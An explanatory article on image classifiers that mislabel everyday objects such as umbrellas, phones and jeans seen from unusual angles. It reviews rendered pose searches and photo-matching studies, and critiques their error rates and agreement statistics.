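# Image Recognition Failures on Real Photographs and Video of Everyday Objects at Unusual Angles

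## What counts as a misclassification caused by viewpoint

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows. The label can depend on where the camera was. A side view of an open umbrella shows a dome, a shaft and a hooked handle, and a decent classifier will very likely return "umbrella". From directly above the tip, the same umbrella is a disc with ribs running out from the centre. The canopy hides the shaft and the handle, and the classifier may return an unrelated label. Researchers first found many errors of this kind in computer graphics, where it is easy to turn an object to any angle. It is harder to find out how often they happen when real cameras record real objects, partly because it is difficult to decide which errors the angle caused.

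Most of the classifiers in this research choose from a fixed list of 1,000 labels. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, describe such a model as a function from the pixels of an image to a probability for each label, with the 1,000 probabilities adding up to one. The label with the highest probability is the top-1 prediction, and that probability is its confidence, so an output might read "umbrella, 0.93". The model computes this confidence, and it is not a measured chance of being right. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, warn that models tend to be confident on data unlike anything in their training. A classifier of this sort also cannot decline to answer, because it always predicts whichever of the 1,000 labels has the highest probability.

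The labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that the name can refer to the full collection, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, or to the version researchers mostly use, which has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. The photographs reflect the habits of the people who took them. According to *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large library of 3D models, ImageNet's subjects generally face the camera in a canonical orientation.

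*What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) traces the term "canonical view" to a 1981 paper by Palmer, Rosch and Chase. Psychologists have used the term for the view of an object that people rate best, imagine first, would photograph, name fastest or look at longest, and these views may differ. For classifiers, it is enough to define it as the view from which people usually photograph the object, such as an upright umbrella seen from the side. Blanz and colleagues list several possible reasons that help explain why photographers choose such views, including that few important features are hidden, a small turn does not change the picture much, the view is familiar, and it fits the way people use the object.

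An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Six numbers describe it: three translations (left or right, up or down, nearer or farther) and three rotations (yaw, pitch and roll). Viewpoint is the camera's position and direction relative to the object. An unusual pose can make a picture out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on. This alone is not an error, since the model may well label the picture correctly.

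### What a change of angle does to the picture

Because of foreshortening, a small turn changes a phone's apparent width much more when the phone is nearly edge-on than when it faces the camera. If a phone 75 mm wide and 8 mm thick is far enough away that perspective hardly matters, turning it $\theta$ degrees from face-on about its long axis gives it an apparent width of $75\cos\theta + 8\sin\theta$ millimetres. The width is still about 75 mm after the first ten degrees and is down to 44 mm at 60 degrees. Over the last ten degrees before edge-on, it falls from 21 mm to 8 mm.

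Turning an object also hides some parts and exposes others. The screen disappears and a row of buttons comes into view, or the umbrella's canopy covers its handle. Stretching or shrinking the original picture cannot produce the new one, because the new one shows surfaces that the original did not. Rotation about the camera's line of sight is the exception, because it only spins the object within the frame.

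An object photographed from twice the distance appears half as tall and covers a quarter of the area in the picture. Moving the camera from the side of an umbrella to a point above its tip will probably change the distance too, unless someone measures it. At close range, perspective also distorts the umbrella's shape by enlarging the tip relative to the rim.

*A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special* (Stewart, Fleming and Schütz, 2024), a study of human vision, measures the difference between two views of an object as a single number. It matches points on the object's surface across the two views, draws the 3D arrow from each point's old position to its new one, projects the arrows onto the image plane, and averages their lengths. By this measure, the amount of visual change produced by a ten-degree turn depends on the object and on where the turn begins.

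Stewart and colleagues treat a change of viewpoint and a change of object pose as equivalent, and geometrically they are. Turning and shifting a rigid object sends each surface point $v$ to $Rv + T$, where $R$ combines yaw, pitch and roll and $T$ is the shift. If the camera moves instead, to position $c$ with orientation $Q$, the point lies at $Q^{-1}(v - c)$ in the camera's coordinates. When $Q = R^{-1}$ and $c = -R^{-1}T$, the two expressions are equal for every point on the object, so the outline, the foreshortening and the hidden parts are the same.

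This equivalence does not extend to lighting and background. If somebody tips the umbrella towards a fixed camera, the light falls on a different part of the canopy and the background stays the same. If the camera moves above the umbrella instead, the light on the canopy stays roughly the same but the floor becomes the background. This makes it harder to attribute an error to the angle, because classifiers can rely on backgrounds. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway behind the car. Similarly, a wrong label for an umbrella seen from above may be partly due to the floor tiles. Soft objects are harder still, because jeans on a hanger and jeans on a bed differ in shape as well as in pose.

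### Who the adversary is

Alcorn and colleagues define adversarial examples as "inputs specially crafted by an adversary to cause a target model to misbehave". Used loosely, "physical adversarial example" can mean almost any real object that a vision model gets strikingly wrong. This looser meaning covers cases with very different adversaries, as well as cases with no adversary at all.

Suppose a camera passes over an umbrella left on the pavement and the umbrella is mislabelled. This error is an accident, because nobody altered the umbrella or chose the angle to cause a mistake, and what matters for such accidents is how often they happen. Alcorn and colleagues class such inputs as natural rather than adversarial, but they also write of "adversarial poses" in ordinary photographs from the Internet, which shows how easily the two terms get mixed up.

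An adversarial viewpoint is a view of an unaltered object, such as an umbrella, that someone finds by trying many views and keeping the ones a particular model misclassifies. The 2018 study by Alcorn and colleagues searched over the poses of 3D models. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) instead varied the camera's position, the point it is aimed at, its up direction, and the lens's field of view. The adversary is whoever runs the search, so far usually a researcher looking for weaknesses. A hostile adversary would have to get the camera or the object into the bad position and keep it there, which is hard if the camera belongs to someone else. A successful search shows only that a bad view exists, and it may be one that no camera would ever encounter.

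Hand-held filming falls somewhere between finding errors by accident and searching for them. Alcorn and colleagues filmed a phone, jeans, a street sign and an umbrella without using an algorithm to choose the camera angles, but they looked for strange angles and extracted the frames that the model misclassified.

Errors are a separate case when an attacker has altered the object by adding a pattern, sticker or texture meant to cause them. A printed pattern on or near the object is called an adversarial patch. The attacker controls the object's surface but usually not the viewing angle, so camera movement makes the attack harder. Attackers typically address this with expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views instead of one. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of test images or video frames in which the attack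 produces the intended error.

The cases can also overlap in a single experiment. If a model mislabels a patterned umbrella filmed from directly above, it might also mislabel a plain one from that angle. Measuring how much the pattern contributed to the error requires filming a plain umbrella from the same position.

### A strict definition of pose failure

In the basic sense, a pose failure occurs when a model mislabels an unaltered object that it labels correctly in a canonical view. A stricter test also requires that a person can still name the object in the failing view, and that the predicted label is not another acceptable name for what the picture shows. Both requirements exclude errors that could otherwise be wrongly attributed to viewpoint.

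An error can be attributed to viewpoint only if the classifier labels the same object correctly from its canonical, or usual, view. If it mislabels a pair of jeans even when they hang straight and face the camera, the cut or the colour may be causing its error from below. A correct label from the canonical view is only weak evidence if it comes from a single frame at low confidence. Many objects have more than one usual view (a phone's could be the lit screen or the back of the case), and an experimenter who picks one after seeing the outputs can nearly always find one that the model gets right. It is better to choose the view beforehand, and to keep the light and background as similar across views as the setting allows.

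The requirement that a person can name the object excludes cases like the phone seen exactly edge-on. The picture shows only a dark bar, which could as well be a ruler or the edge of a thin book, so a wrong label reflects a lack of information in the picture. Blanz and colleagues note that people may also find recognition difficult when a view hides crucial features. They do not expect people to easily recognise "accidental" views, which change in kind with even a small rotation. Photograph collections have the same problem. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, had an expert relabel pictures of weasels and their relatives. The expert marked some as ambiguous because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were out of sight.

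The conditions under which a person names the object matter too. Whoever held the camera knows that the bar is a phone, and so does anyone who watched the preceding seconds of video, so a fair judge sees only the single frame that the model got. Viewing time and answer format also make a difference. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), viewers chose between two names for each object, which is easier than naming it unaided.

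A fair objection to excluding ambiguous views is that a car cannot skip a frame because a person would have found it unclear. Alcorn and colleagues argue that a self-driving car must estimate at least some attributes of an unknown object in its path. They also hold that strange poses of known classes should get correct labels, but concede in their discussion that assigning an arbitrary pose to a class is an ill-posed task. The naming requirement is a reasonable way to resolve this tension. An error counts against the model if a person can name the object. If nobody can, the error may still be dangerous, but it is not evidence that the model handles angles worse than the picture permits.

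Finally, the label must clearly conflict with what the image shows. Suppose the camera looks down at a folded pair of jeans and the model labels them as a similar garment, such as a skirt. If both legs are visible, the label is plainly wrong, though the error is mild. If the frame shows only a waistband and some denim, "skirt" is a fair description of what is visible, and there is no clear failure.

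ImageNet scoring often counts correct predictions as errors, because each photograph has one label and many photographs deserve several. According to Kisel and colleagues, the workers who checked the labels only had to confirm that the named object was in the picture, and they were not offered alternatives. Some classes are nearly identical, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglasses" and "sunglass". There is also an "iPod" class, so a model could give that label to a phone lying face up with a dark screen without mishandling the viewpoint. Kisel and colleagues sorted 151 problematic classes into 48 groups, and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) criticises the usual scoring more generally because it can penalise a correct description that differs from the official label. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a panel of experts reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by two leading models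 on ordinary ImageNet pictures. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), counts 298 of these in which the prediction was correct, the picture was ambiguous or the official label was faulty.

Peychev and colleagues offer a usable way to grade the remaining cases. They accept a prediction that names the same class or a broader one, such as "tusker" for an African elephant. They do not automatically accept "African elephant" for a tusker, which might be a boar. They also accept the name of any other labelled object in the picture. They count confusions between similar classes as minor, and they defined 161 groups of such classes by asking whether an untrained person could reasonably mix them up. Labelling jeans as a similar garment could count as minor under this rule, but labelling them as a vehicle would not. They also treat an error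 on an untypical example of a class as explained, and therefore less severe. That rule does not suit research on viewpoint, because tests for pose failures are meant to find errors on untypical views of familiar objects.

Which labels count as correct also depends on the classes a model can choose from. An object detector, which locates objects as well as labelling them, may have learned from a dataset with only 80 classes, none of them jeans. When Alcorn and colleagues tested such a detector, they counted "person" as the matching label for jeans. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may have no fixed list of classes, so someone has to decide whether to accept "denim" or "trousers".

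Much of the evidence on pose failures comes from renders, which are images computed from a 3D model of an object. The reality gap is the difference between a render and a photograph of the same scene, and the effect of that difference on a model's output. A classifier could mislabel a rendered umbrella because the cloth looks like plastic, but correctly label a real umbrella photographed from the same angle.

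The base rate is how often a model fails on a set of images before anyone selects the ones it got wrong. Ten misread frames are a 25% failure rate in a video of forty frames but only 0.25% in a video of four thousand, so the rate can't be worked out from the misread frames alone.

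## Searches for misclassified poses in rendered scenes

Renders make it easy to measure how often a classifier fails across poses, because a program can put a 3D model of an umbrella into a million random poses, render each one, and count the classifier's errors. Alcorn and colleagues did this for 30 objects in 2018 and presented the work in 2019 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. They reported that classifiers mislabel 97% of the "pose space" of objects they recognise from ordinary views. That number depends heavily on how the poses were sampled, and the classifiers are now old. The main one, Google's Inception-v3, dates from 2016 and labels 77.45% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly.

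### How the search works

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept 30, each of an object from a different ImageNet class that a car might encounter on the road. Most are vehicles, but the others include a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. They kept models that looked realistic when rendered and that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence, so the classifier was likely to recognise each object from its usual side.

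A renderer is a program that turns a description of a scene into a picture. The description, written $\phi$, has five parts: the object's surface as a mesh of triangles, the images that colour this surface, the background, the camera and the lighting. During a search these stay fixed and only the pose changes. The list $w$ holds the six pose numbers, and for each new $w$ the program turns and shifts the mesh to match. The aim is to find

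$$w^* = \arg\max_{w} f_t(R(w;\phi))$$

Here $R$ is the renderer, and $R(w;\phi)$ is the picture of the object in pose $w$. The classifier $f$ assigns that picture a probability $f_t$ for a particular wrong label $t$, and $\arg\max$ selects the pose $w^*$ that makes this probability highest. If the object is a school bus and $t$ is "snowplow", then $w^*$ is the pose in which the classifier gives "snowplow" the highest probability.

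All the renders in the search have a plain grey background, the average colour of ImageNet's pictures, so the classifier has no scenery to rely on.

Random search, the simplest method, draws each new pose without using earlier results. It picks each angle uniformly from the full circle and the depth uniformly from a range of 28 units, then chooses a horizontal and vertical position that keeps the object's centre in the frame.

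The alternative method estimates how each pose number affects the classifier's loss, which falls as the probability of the target label rises. The program raises and lowers one number slightly, renders both versions, and divides the difference in loss by the difference between the two values. Doing this for every number gives a finite-difference gradient, and the program then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It does all this 100 times. Because 0 and 360 degrees are the same angle, it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which makes nine numbers instead of six.

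To compare the methods, Alcorn and colleagues gave each object 50 target labels and ran 50 trials per target. In the median case, random search reached the target label in 78% of trials and the gradient method in 92%. The median of the highest target probabilities was 0.29 for random search and 0.41 for the gradient method. The targets were fairly easy, since they were the 50 wrong labels that random search had already produced most often for that object. The gradient method also needs 18 renders per step, so its better results probably required much more computation. A third method, which took its gradients from a renderer designed to supply them, had a hit rate of only 32%, but its setup differed too much for a direct comparison.

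None of this optimisation went into the 97% figure, which comes entirely from random draws.

### What Inception-v3 got right and wrong

For the ordinary views, Alcorn and colleagues rotated each object about its vertical axis in 30-degree steps at three distances, producing 36 pictures per object. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these pictures correctly. The team then drew three million random poses per object, a million under each of three lighting settings. The median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%, a median error rate of about 97%.

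Accuracy varied widely around the median, as the per-object results in the supplementary materials for *Strike (with) a Pose* show. Inception-v3 correctly classified 49.88% of the umbrella's random poses, the best result of the 30 objects. The street sign came second with 26.32% and the phone fourth with 14.97%. The jeans, at 2.71%, were close to the median. Most of the vehicles scored lower, down to 0.29% for the jeep. The mean over all objects was about 7%. The scoring may partly explain the vehicles' low results, because ImageNet has many similar vehicle classes, and a police van that the model labels as a minivan counts as a failure.

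Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on five balls, which look much the same from every side. Three soccer balls had error rates of 4%, 4% and 5%. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of 47% and 48%, though many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. The contrast with the 30 main objects suggests that shape matters a great deal, but soccer balls also have a distinctive pattern and may appear in more varied photographs, which could help explain their low error rates.

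Alcorn and colleagues also tested changes to one pose parameter at a time. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the model had labelled correctly, gave a single parameter 100 new random values, and recorded how often the label became wrong and the smallest change that caused an error.

| What changed | Redraws that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
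| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

All the values are medians. The changes in the last three rows are measured from random poses that the model happened to get right, often without much confidence, so they don't show that turning an object eight or ten degrees from its usual view will fool the model. Across the whole search, the typical confidence was 0.41 for correct labels and 0.21 for wrong ones. The changes are also only approximate minima. A hundred random draws around a circle leave gaps of a few degrees, so a smaller turn might also have worked.

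On the other hand, if errors were scattered at random among the angles, the nearest failing draw would typically have been only about two degrees away. The actual distance of eight to ten degrees means that correct labels come in small patches surrounded by errors.

The model made some of its errors with high confidence. Among errors with a confidence of at least 0.7, it still gave the typical object 240 different wrong labels.

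### What the 97% figure measures

Inception-v3 correctly classifies about 77% of ImageNet's photographs but only about 3% of these random renders. The gap comes from the choice of pictures, since people do not photograph buses upside down, at random distances, against an empty grey background. The 3.09% accuracy on renders (a 97% error rate) therefore does not measure accuracy on photographs or estimate how often a real camera would encounter a pose failure.

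Distance is probably the largest problem. Random search drew depth uniformly from a range of 28 units, while the ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8 units. If both tests used the same scale and lens, at least 20 of the 28 units lie beyond the farthest ordinary view, so at least 71% of the random poses showed the object smaller than any ordinary view did.

Alcorn and colleagues noticed this effect. Their correct classifications clustered near the camera, and they built a version of random search that looks for promising depths first. They did not publish accuracy by depth, however, so readers can't calculate how much of the 97% comes from small objects. It could be a large share, because redrawing the depth alone made a correct label wrong 81% of the time in the single-number test.

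Distance cannot explain all the errors, though. Redrawing only the pitch, at a depth where the model had just classified the object correctly, caused an error 83% of the time. The soccer balls also had error rates of only 4% or 5% in random search, so small image size rarely caused errors when the object looked nearly the same from every angle.

More recent evidence also points to both distance and angle. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,618 3D models from 560 ImageNet classes. They rendered 5,000 pictures each of objects from 100 of these classes, varying nine properties of the camera, light and background. They then used regressions to find which properties best predicted the margin by which the correct label scored above or below its strongest rival. Camera distance had the largest average effect in the linear regressions. Camera elevation had a strong curved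 effect, with the margin dropping disproportionately at very high and very low angles. Distance and elevation were among the top three predictors for all 20 classifiers, including Inception-v3. The study dates from May 2026, but the classifiers' designs date from 2012 to 2022, so it provides little evidence about the newest models. Galella and colleagues also warn that their setup compares sensitivities and does not measure how robust a model would be in use.

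Several smaller issues affect the comparison between 83% and 3%. The ordinary views had a white background and different lighting, so pose was not the only difference. Lighting alone probably explains little of the drop, since the typical object's accuracy varied by at most 2.29 percentage points across the three lighting settings. That is small compared with the fall from 83%, though not compared with 3.09%. Drawing three angles uniformly also over-represents pitches near a quarter turn up or down, compared with drawing orientations uniformly.

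The error count also included renders that the strict definition of a pose failure would exclude, such as a phone so far away that it covers only a few pixels. The results still support the narrower claim that when Inception-v3 labelled an object correctly in one pose, turning the object to a random angle about one axis usually made the label wrong, even at the same depth.

### Whether other models fail on the same poses

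An adversarial example found by attacking one model transfers if another model also misclassifies it. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues picked 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. They tested these poses on two other classifiers, AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2016). The median error rates were 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

AlexNet's high rate is weak evidence of transfer, because its median error on random poses of the same 30 objects was already 99.67%. Choosing poses that Inception-v3 got wrong raised AlexNet's error by only about 0.2 percentage points. ResNet-50's 99.4% is hard to interpret because there is no matching base rate for it.

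The labels are slightly better evidence of shared mistakes. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its errors. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would produce far less agreement, but a fair baseline would be higher than random guessing if both models tend to give unclear pictures the same few labels.

The comparison with YOLOv3 is more convincing because it has a proper control. YOLOv3 is a 2018 object detector trained on a different photograph collection. Alcorn and colleagues tested it on the 13 objects that had a matching class and that it recognized well from ordinary views, with 93.80% accuracy. Its accuracy was 81.03% on the control set, random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, and 24.50% on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. YOLOv3 therefore recognized objects in many random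 poses, and its failures were concentrated on the poses that Inception-v3 had also got wrong.

The everyday objects differ here too, according to the supplementary materials. YOLOv3's accuracy fell from 86.67% to 25.04% on the street sign and from 96.67% to 69.85% on the jeans, where "person" counted as the right answer. It fell only from 83.33% to 67.19% on the umbrella, which YOLOv3 still found in about two thirds of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. The phone was not among the 13 objects.

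Distance may also explain part of this gap. Inception-v3's correct poses cluster near the camera, so objects probably appear larger in the control group than in the failing group. The result shows that the two models tend to misclassify the same renders, but a fair test of whether both have trouble with unusual angles would need the same range of object sizes in each group.

### Failures inside the range of training views

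Alcorn and colleagues suggested that the models may fail because the training photographs leave out uncommon poses, or because the models are fragile even close to familiar poses. To support the first explanation, they compared a selection of failing renders with the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training pictures of the same class and found no similar-looking matches. If missing poses were the only cause, a model trained on every pose should do much better.

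In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million pictures of objects from 11 categories, with 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting for each 3D model. Every camera direction was equally likely, so no side of an object was rare. They then trained classifiers on these pictures and searched for errors within the range of camera and lighting settings used in training.

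CMA-Search starts from a view that the classifier labels correctly. It draws a batch of slightly different camera settings from a bell-shaped distribution around that starting point, renders them, and checks the labels. If any label is wrong, it stops. Otherwise it keeps the settings that give the correct label the lowest probability, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards them, and draws again, for up to 15 rounds. The search uses no gradients, which is useful when there are only a few settings to vary and the probability changes abruptly between neighbouring views.

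For 71% of the views that ResNet18, a small relative of ResNet-50, labelled correctly, the search found an error nearby. The average camera change was 1.83% of the range. For ViT, a transformer model, the search succeeded for 85% of views with an average change of 1.34%. Two networks designed to tolerate shifts of the object within the picture did better, but the search still succeeded for 45% and 53% of their views. Changing only the lighting produced an error in 42% of cases for ResNet18, with a larger average change of 6.52%.

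These results show that a model can fail on a view even when its training range includes that view. They also suggest that where the failures occur depends on the training pictures. Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera settings that caused errors, but the ImageNet-trained classifiers in the study by Galella and colleagues did systematically worse at long distances and extreme elevations. Galella and colleagues attribute this to a presumed shortage of such views in ImageNet. The two explanations seem compatible, since gaps in the training photographs could explain why some angles are so much worse than others, and local fragility could explain the errors that remain when there are no such gaps.

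The evidence for fragility also has limits. The classifiers were not very accurate even on ordinary draws from the same range, where ResNet18 scored 75% and ViT 58%. When a model gets a quarter of all views wrong, finding a misclassified view close to a correctly classified one is not very surprising. Madan and colleagues also gave every object the same plain surface, which removed cues such as the writing on a street sign. A better-trained model with realistic objects might have far fewer errors close to correctly classified views.

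They also tried the search on ImageNet photographs, using a model that generates slightly shifted views from a single picture. The search found errors by ResNet18 and by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They present these errors only as examples and concede that the generated views may fall outside the range of the original photographs.

### Later searches

Purchased 3D models limit a search to objects that somebody has already modelled. Later methods build models from photographs instead. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes one such method, ViewFool (2022), which uses pictures of an object from many sides to fit a neural radiance field, a network that can generate the object's appearance from new angles. ViewFool then searches for a range of viewpoints that cause misclassification, rather than a single one. Its tests covered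 100 objects.

Galella and colleagues used the same kind of evolutionary search as Madan and colleagues, but to find correctly labelled views. When testing ViT-B/16, a version of ViT, they found at least one such view for 2,605 of their 2,618 3D models, typically after seven rounds of six renders. The search failed for five 3D models, mostly of long, thin objects such as trains and a chain, with all three classifiers used in this check. ViT-B/16 recognised all five once the camera moved closer. Searches can easily find both correctly labelled and misclassified views of the same object, so finding one is little evidence of how common such views are.

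*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to vision-language models and needed only one photograph per object. The system cuts the object out of the photograph, estimates its 3D shape, puts it in a new pose, and blends it back into the scene. The search covers rotation about three axes, shifts in two directions and changes in size, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable to people. A separate model scores how natural each picture looks, to discourage the search from relying on distorted images to cause errors.

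OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP, correctly labelled 98.0% of the original photographs, 62.6% of the pictures with random poses, and 18.0% of those with the worst poses found. The random-pose figure is about 20 times the 3.09% from 2018. The models and pictures differ too much to attribute the increase to progress, and the limits on pose could account for much of it.

The search lowered accuracy much less for GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. Its accuracy in answering questions about the pictures was 75.4% on the originals, 56.3% with random poses and 50.3% at the worst poses found, so most of the drop came before any search. Some of the drop may not be due to pose, since the original photographs were untouched while every picture with a new pose had gone through 3D reconstruction and blending. Ruan and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's internals, so they searched against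 a version of CLIP and reused the resulting pictures, which may have weakened the attack.

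## Photographs matched to renders

To find out whether a classifier that misidentifies an object in a rendered pose would also misidentify it in a real photograph, a researcher needs pairs of images, each with a photograph and a render of the same kind of object in the same pose. One way to make a pair is to take a photograph that the classifier got wrong, turn a 3D model to the same pose and check whether the classifier also gets the render wrong. The other is to take a render that the classifier got wrong and photograph a real object in the same pose.

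When Alcorn and colleagues matched photographs with renders, they started from photographs found on the Internet. They write that this verified that the poses they had discovered transfer to the real world, but they did not photograph any of those poses for the test. Starting from failing photographs gives the share of real failures that a renderer can reproduce. Judging the 2018 search requires the share of simulated failures that are real, and measuring that means starting from failing renders.

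### Rendering the pose in a photograph

Alcorn and colleagues paired 116 photographs with matching renders to check the quality of their renders. For each pair, they downloaded a photograph of an object such as a car, erased the object in Adobe Photoshop and had the software fill the gap with matching background. They then placed a render of a similar 3D model on that background and turned it by hand until its pose matched the original. They judged that most of the renders would pass for photographs when seen alone, but they report no results from a formal test with viewers.

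They compared Inception-v3's outputs for only 56 of these pairs. The top-1 prediction was the same for the photograph and the render in 40 of them (71.43%). The 56 pairs show 17 objects that were not used in the search. The team added these objects because it could find photographs of exactly the same product, such as a 2014 Mercedes-Benz coupe, and it drew them with a different renderer from the one used for the 97% figure. The other 60 pairs show the 30 objects from the search, with two pairs per object, and the supplementary materials give no agreement figure for them.

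Without Inception-v3's accuracy on the 56 pairs, the 71.43% agreement rate is little evidence that the classifier fails on a photograph and its matching render together. Two pictures get the same label whenever the classifier is right about both, so easy pictures produce a lot of agreement. If it were as accurate on these pairs as on ImageNet photographs (77%) and ordinary renders (83%), and its errors on photographs were independent of its errors on renders, it would label both pictures correctly in 64% of pairs, which is not far below the observed 71%. Its real accuracies on the pairs may have been quite different. The shared background probably also raised agreement, since the classifier could use cues from the same street or car park in both pictures.

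### The 150 failing photographs

Alcorn and colleagues also collected 150 photographs from the Internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of the 30 objects in the search, and made matching renders. They separated the photographs that looked out-of-distribution from those that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. Inception-v3 misclassified 98.3% of the renders matched to the out-of-distribution photographs, but correctly labelled about 45% of those matched to the ImageNet-like ones. In some pairs, it gave the photograph and the render the same wrong label, such as "spatula" for a street sign or "lawn mower" for a tow truck.

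They did not publish the size of either group. If each photograph had one render and belonged to one of the two groups, a failure rate of 98.3% is only possible in a group of 58 to 60 photographs with one correctly labelled render, or 115 to 121 with two. About 72% of all 150 renders would have been mislabelled in the first case, and about 90% in the second.

The 45% could arise even if the renders were good. When an ordinary-looking photograph is misclassified, the cause is probably something other than pose, such as clutter or an odd specimen. The render shows a different specimen, which the team had kept because Inception-v3 recognised it with high confidence. The photographs were also chosen because they had been misclassified, while the renders were not chosen this way. Where a photograph had failed by a narrow margin, almost any change to the picture could have corrected the label.

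### Why 98.3% is weaker than it sounds

The 98.3% failure rate among the matched renders is not striking. In the random search, renders of a typical object failed about 97% of the time without any matching to photographs.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Alcorn and colleagues, because the poses in web photographs aren't random. A photographed object probably fills a good part of the frame, whereas many of the random poses put it far away. The renders in this test also had real backgrounds instead of plain grey. The right base rate would be the failure rate of renders in poses that people photograph only rarely, such as that of an overturned bus. That rate is unknown, but it presumably lies between the 17% for ordinary views and the 97% for random poses. The 98.3% would be strong evidence that photographs and renders fail together if the base rate were 30%, but almost no evidence if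 it were 95%.

It would have helped to render, as a control, equally strange poses that Inception-v3 labelled correctly in photographs, such as an overturned bus that it still labelled a school bus. If Inception-v3 had also labelled most of these renders correctly, the 98.3% would reflect something specific to the poses that fail in photographs, rather than only that strange-looking renders fail.

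Without this control, the test also can't detect a bad renderer. If every object had come out as a grey smear, the classifier would have misidentified every render, and agreement with the failing photographs would have been 100%. Alcorn and colleagues' result therefore cannot confirm that the renders are highly realistic, although they take it as confirmation.

The photographs are better evidence than the renders made from them. Inception-v3 misclassified 150 real photographs, and if the reconstruction of the group sizes is right, at least 58 of those looked out-of-distribution. It is unknown how many photographs the team looked through to find the 150 failures, so the photographs can't be used to calculate a base rate either.

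### Photographing the pose in a render

For *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a program for testing vision models on realistic renders, then checked some of its results with photographs taken in a real room. They gathered household objects for which they had 3D models. Some came from YCB, a set of everyday objects used in robotics research, and the team bought others online and scanned them in 3D. They also designed a small studio and rebuilt it as a 3D scene, copying its geometry and materials from reference pictures and reproducing its lighting.

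The classifier was ResNet-18, which labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. In the simulated studio, the program varied each object's position and orientation within a realistic range and recorded the outputs. For each object, Leclerc and colleagues picked ten renders, five that ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong. They put the real object roughly where it appeared in the render and used a phone app they had written to lay a see-through copy of the render, or only its edges, over the live camera picture. Once the object lined up with the overlay, they photographed it with a hand-held iPhone 12 Pro.

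ResNet-18 was either right on both the photograph and the matching render or wrong on both 85% of the time. Two different wrong labels for the same object would still count as agreement. Unlike the test with web photographs, this one included five renders per object that ResNet-18 classified correctly. That makes it much harder for a bad renderer to do well, since one that turned everything into grey smears could not have supplied those renders.

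Ruan and colleagues built a system that puts an object from a single photograph into new poses. They report that people can reproduce the worst poses with real objects and that the errors persist against other backgrounds. This is further evidence that failures can carry over from renders to photographs, but estimating how well a simulator separates good poses from bad ones requires reproducing successes as well.

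### Predictive values and chance agreement

Leclerc and colleagues measured agreement for each object with two rates. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly classified renders whose photographs the classifier also got right. The negative predictive value is the share of misclassified renders whose photographs it also got wrong. "Positive" here means a correct label, so the negative predictive value is the relevant rate for pose failures, since it estimates the chance that a failure found in simulation also occurs in a photograph.

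Half the renders are successes and half are failures, so the overall agreement is the average of the two groups' rates. An average of 85% could mean 85% for both, or 100% for the successes and 70% for the failures, in which case three in ten simulated failures would be false alarms.

Some of the 85% is luck. Half of the selected renders were correct by design. If the outcomes on the photographs had nothing to do with the outcomes on the renders, and the classifier got a share $q$ of the photographs right, the expected agreement would be $0.5q + 0.5(1-q)$, which is 50% whatever $q$ is. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$ and the chance agreement $p_e$ and gives 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Leclerc and colleagues do not report a kappa, but their design and their 85% are enough to calculate one:

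$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

A kappa of 0.70 is good agreement, though less impressive than 85% sounds. For the out-of-distribution web photographs, kappa is zero. Recognition failed on all of those photographs and on 98.3% of the renders, so the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 98.3%. With no successes among the photographs, kappa would be zero at any failure rate among the renders below 100%, and undefined at 100%. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the renders were bad.

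A simulator can find far fewer than 85% of real failures even when both predictive values are 85%. Suppose the classifier fails on 20 of 100 realistic renders. Of those 20 simulated failures, 17 also occur in real photographs. Of the 80 simulated successes, 12 fail when photographed. The simulator therefore finds 17 of the 29 real failures, or 59%.

### What the 85% leaves open

For a single object, each predictive value is based on five renders, so one photograph that turns out differently changes that value by 20 percentage points. Leclerc and colleagues do not say how they chose the ten renders per object from the many available. If they favoured clear successes and clear failures, agreement would probably be higher than for typical renders.

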